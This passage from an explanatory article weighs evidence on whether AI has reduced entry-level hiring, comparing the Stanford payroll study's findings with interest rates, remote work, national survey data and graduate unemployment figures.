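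The gap's continued growth doesn't prove that AI took over as the cause. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and reached 19% 11 months later. It grew by about half a point a month before July 2025 and by slightly less than that afterward. AI improved greatly over those 11 months, so if its abilities were driving the gap directly, the gap should probably have widened faster. However, employers may be slow to reorganize around new technology, or they may have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve.

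#### Interest rates and overhiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who criticized the Stanford study's first versions, proposed interest rates as an alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford economists replied that rates affect employment generally but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

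The industries most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so accounting for this sensitivity barely changes the gap. Rates have also fallen from their peak, while the gap has kept growing. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how hard the 2022 rate increases hit software companies that relied on cheap funding.

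Technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic can't be the main cause of the gap, because the gap is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

#### Remote work

Deming favors remote work as the explanation, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. CBS News reports that the average unemployment rate for graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. OPB reports that AI did not explain the rise.

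In the payroll records, however, the gap remains large after accounting for remote work. Young people have also lost ground in exposed jobs that are usually done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and found that remote work explained the decline in junior hiring better than AI did. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their method as closely as possible with payroll records, they got the opposite result. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the different data sources.

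This is a bigger problem for the Harvard study, which uses data from the same provider as Lambert and Schindler. Companies that took up remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later. Some of the AI adopters in the Harvard study may therefore have cut junior hiring because fewer people were in the office to train beginners. Comparing juniors with seniors inside each company doesn't rule this out, since remote work could harm juniors more.

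#### Differences from national data

The payroll sample has a larger share of big firms and people in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau, the gap was only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

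| Gap between most and least exposed, ages 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | Payroll records | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance. These industries employed 34% of the young workers in the payroll sample in 2022 and 22% of those in the national survey, which is one reason the overall gap is larger in the payroll records. In education, health and public administration, the national survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others.

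Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey for 2024. Without weights, the overall national gap is about 5 points. Tucker's study of government employment records, published by the Census Bureau, also shows a decline for young workers in exposed industries. So the direction of the Stanford result probably holds for the country, but the 19% figure may not. Some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at smaller firms that the sample doesn't cover.

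### Graduate unemployment and underemployment

News reports about AI and first jobs often cite figures from the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*. It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. In the last quarter of 2025, 5.7% of them were unemployed. Among those with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, meaning they worked in occupations that don't usually require a degree.

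Unemployment has since eased to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, while underemployment was again 42.5% (*College graduate unemployment eases*, 2026). The national rate was 4.2% in September, according to SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026), and 4.0% in November, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

Graduates are more likely to be unemployed than workers in general, which used to be unusual. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, when the economist Lawrence Katz said it was "feeling like a recession" for them, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. Young people who told Gallup around that time that AI is risky had good reason to worry about work.

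These figures can't isolate AI's effect. Graduates lost their employment advantage too early for AI to have caused it. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the change to early 2019, before the pandemic and almost four years before ChatGPT. The gap has since grown to the widest on record. AI may have contributed to that growth, but so may other changes in the job market.

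The unemployment rate also combines graduates who wanted to become nurses with those who wanted to become programmers. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation, so statisticians can't classify her by exposure to AI. Poleg adds in *Graduate unemployment* that recent graduates are younger and less experienced than the workers they are compared with.

The underemployment rate has similar problems. A history graduate working in a café counts as underemployed whether the job she wanted was automated, a hiring freeze kept her out of it, or she likes working there. Some graduates also start in such jobs and move on. The rate was at least as high in 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

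From late 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, graduate unemployment fell while the Stanford gap kept widening. These trends are compatible because if a graduate who can't find work in marketing takes a warehouse job, unemployment falls but the number of young people in exposed occupations stays low. The graduate may still feel that AI has deprived her of a career.

### Economists who find little or no effect

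Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, which is evidence against the fear that AI is making it much harder to find a first job. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. This group's unemployment rate is always nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. The graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

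The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. Including them raises the graduate unemployment rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate shows no significant increase either.

Fairlie and Wu's comparison of 2026 with the previous four years is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline since 2023, because AI could already have been reducing hiring in most of those four years. Their measure also counts a marketing graduate working in a warehouse as employed.

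Other economists think the problem is weak hiring overall. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes this to a low hiring rate across industries, which hurts people without a job more than those who already have one. The information sector, where AI should matter most, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. The same series reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more exposed to AI.

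The low hiring rate surely explains part of young people's difficulties, and Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo makes a similar argument. It explains less well why beginners in exposed occupations have done so much worse than other beginners. A hiring freeze may hit people in their early twenties harder in exposed occupations because people tend to enter them after college, at 22 or later, but the Stanford economists found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. That finding also weakens the comparison between graduates and non-graduates, since AI may be affecting both.

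The newest research is still divided. Fairlie and Wu list four recent studies that found sizable declines among young or AI-exposed workers, and four that found limited effects or favored other causes. One of the first four used unemployment claims from California and found tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. If that is right, employers there have cut existing staff as well as leaving posts unfilled. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research that found less hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022.

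In a summary of their revised study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his coauthors write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

### Which beginners have the most reason to worry

The risk seems to depend on how people use AI in an occupation. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on how people use its model Claude, separating requests to do a task from requests for help with one. In the payroll records, young people's employment fell most in occupations where a large share of requests were for Claude to do a task, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly used AI for help. On this evidence, a beginner who only answers standard customer questions has more reason to worry than one who uses AI to prepare for meetings.

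Exposure to AI alone poorly predicts how any particular career will fare. Employment of young workers rose between 2022 and 2026 in about 30% of the most exposed occupations and about 60% of the least exposed.

Where young workers live, where they studied and their gender may matter too. The decline among the most exposed young workers was about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and smallest in the states where they use it least. At the companies in the Harvard study, juniors from mid-ranking universities fared worse than those from the most or least prestigious ones. Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and in the payroll records, young women's employment has fallen more than young men's.

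The results differ most by age. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was only about 5 points in the sample of firms observed since 2018, and could be due to chance. Hrynowski suggested that poor entry-level prospects may explain why the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest about AI, but the payroll records show the clearest decline among people aged 22 to 25.
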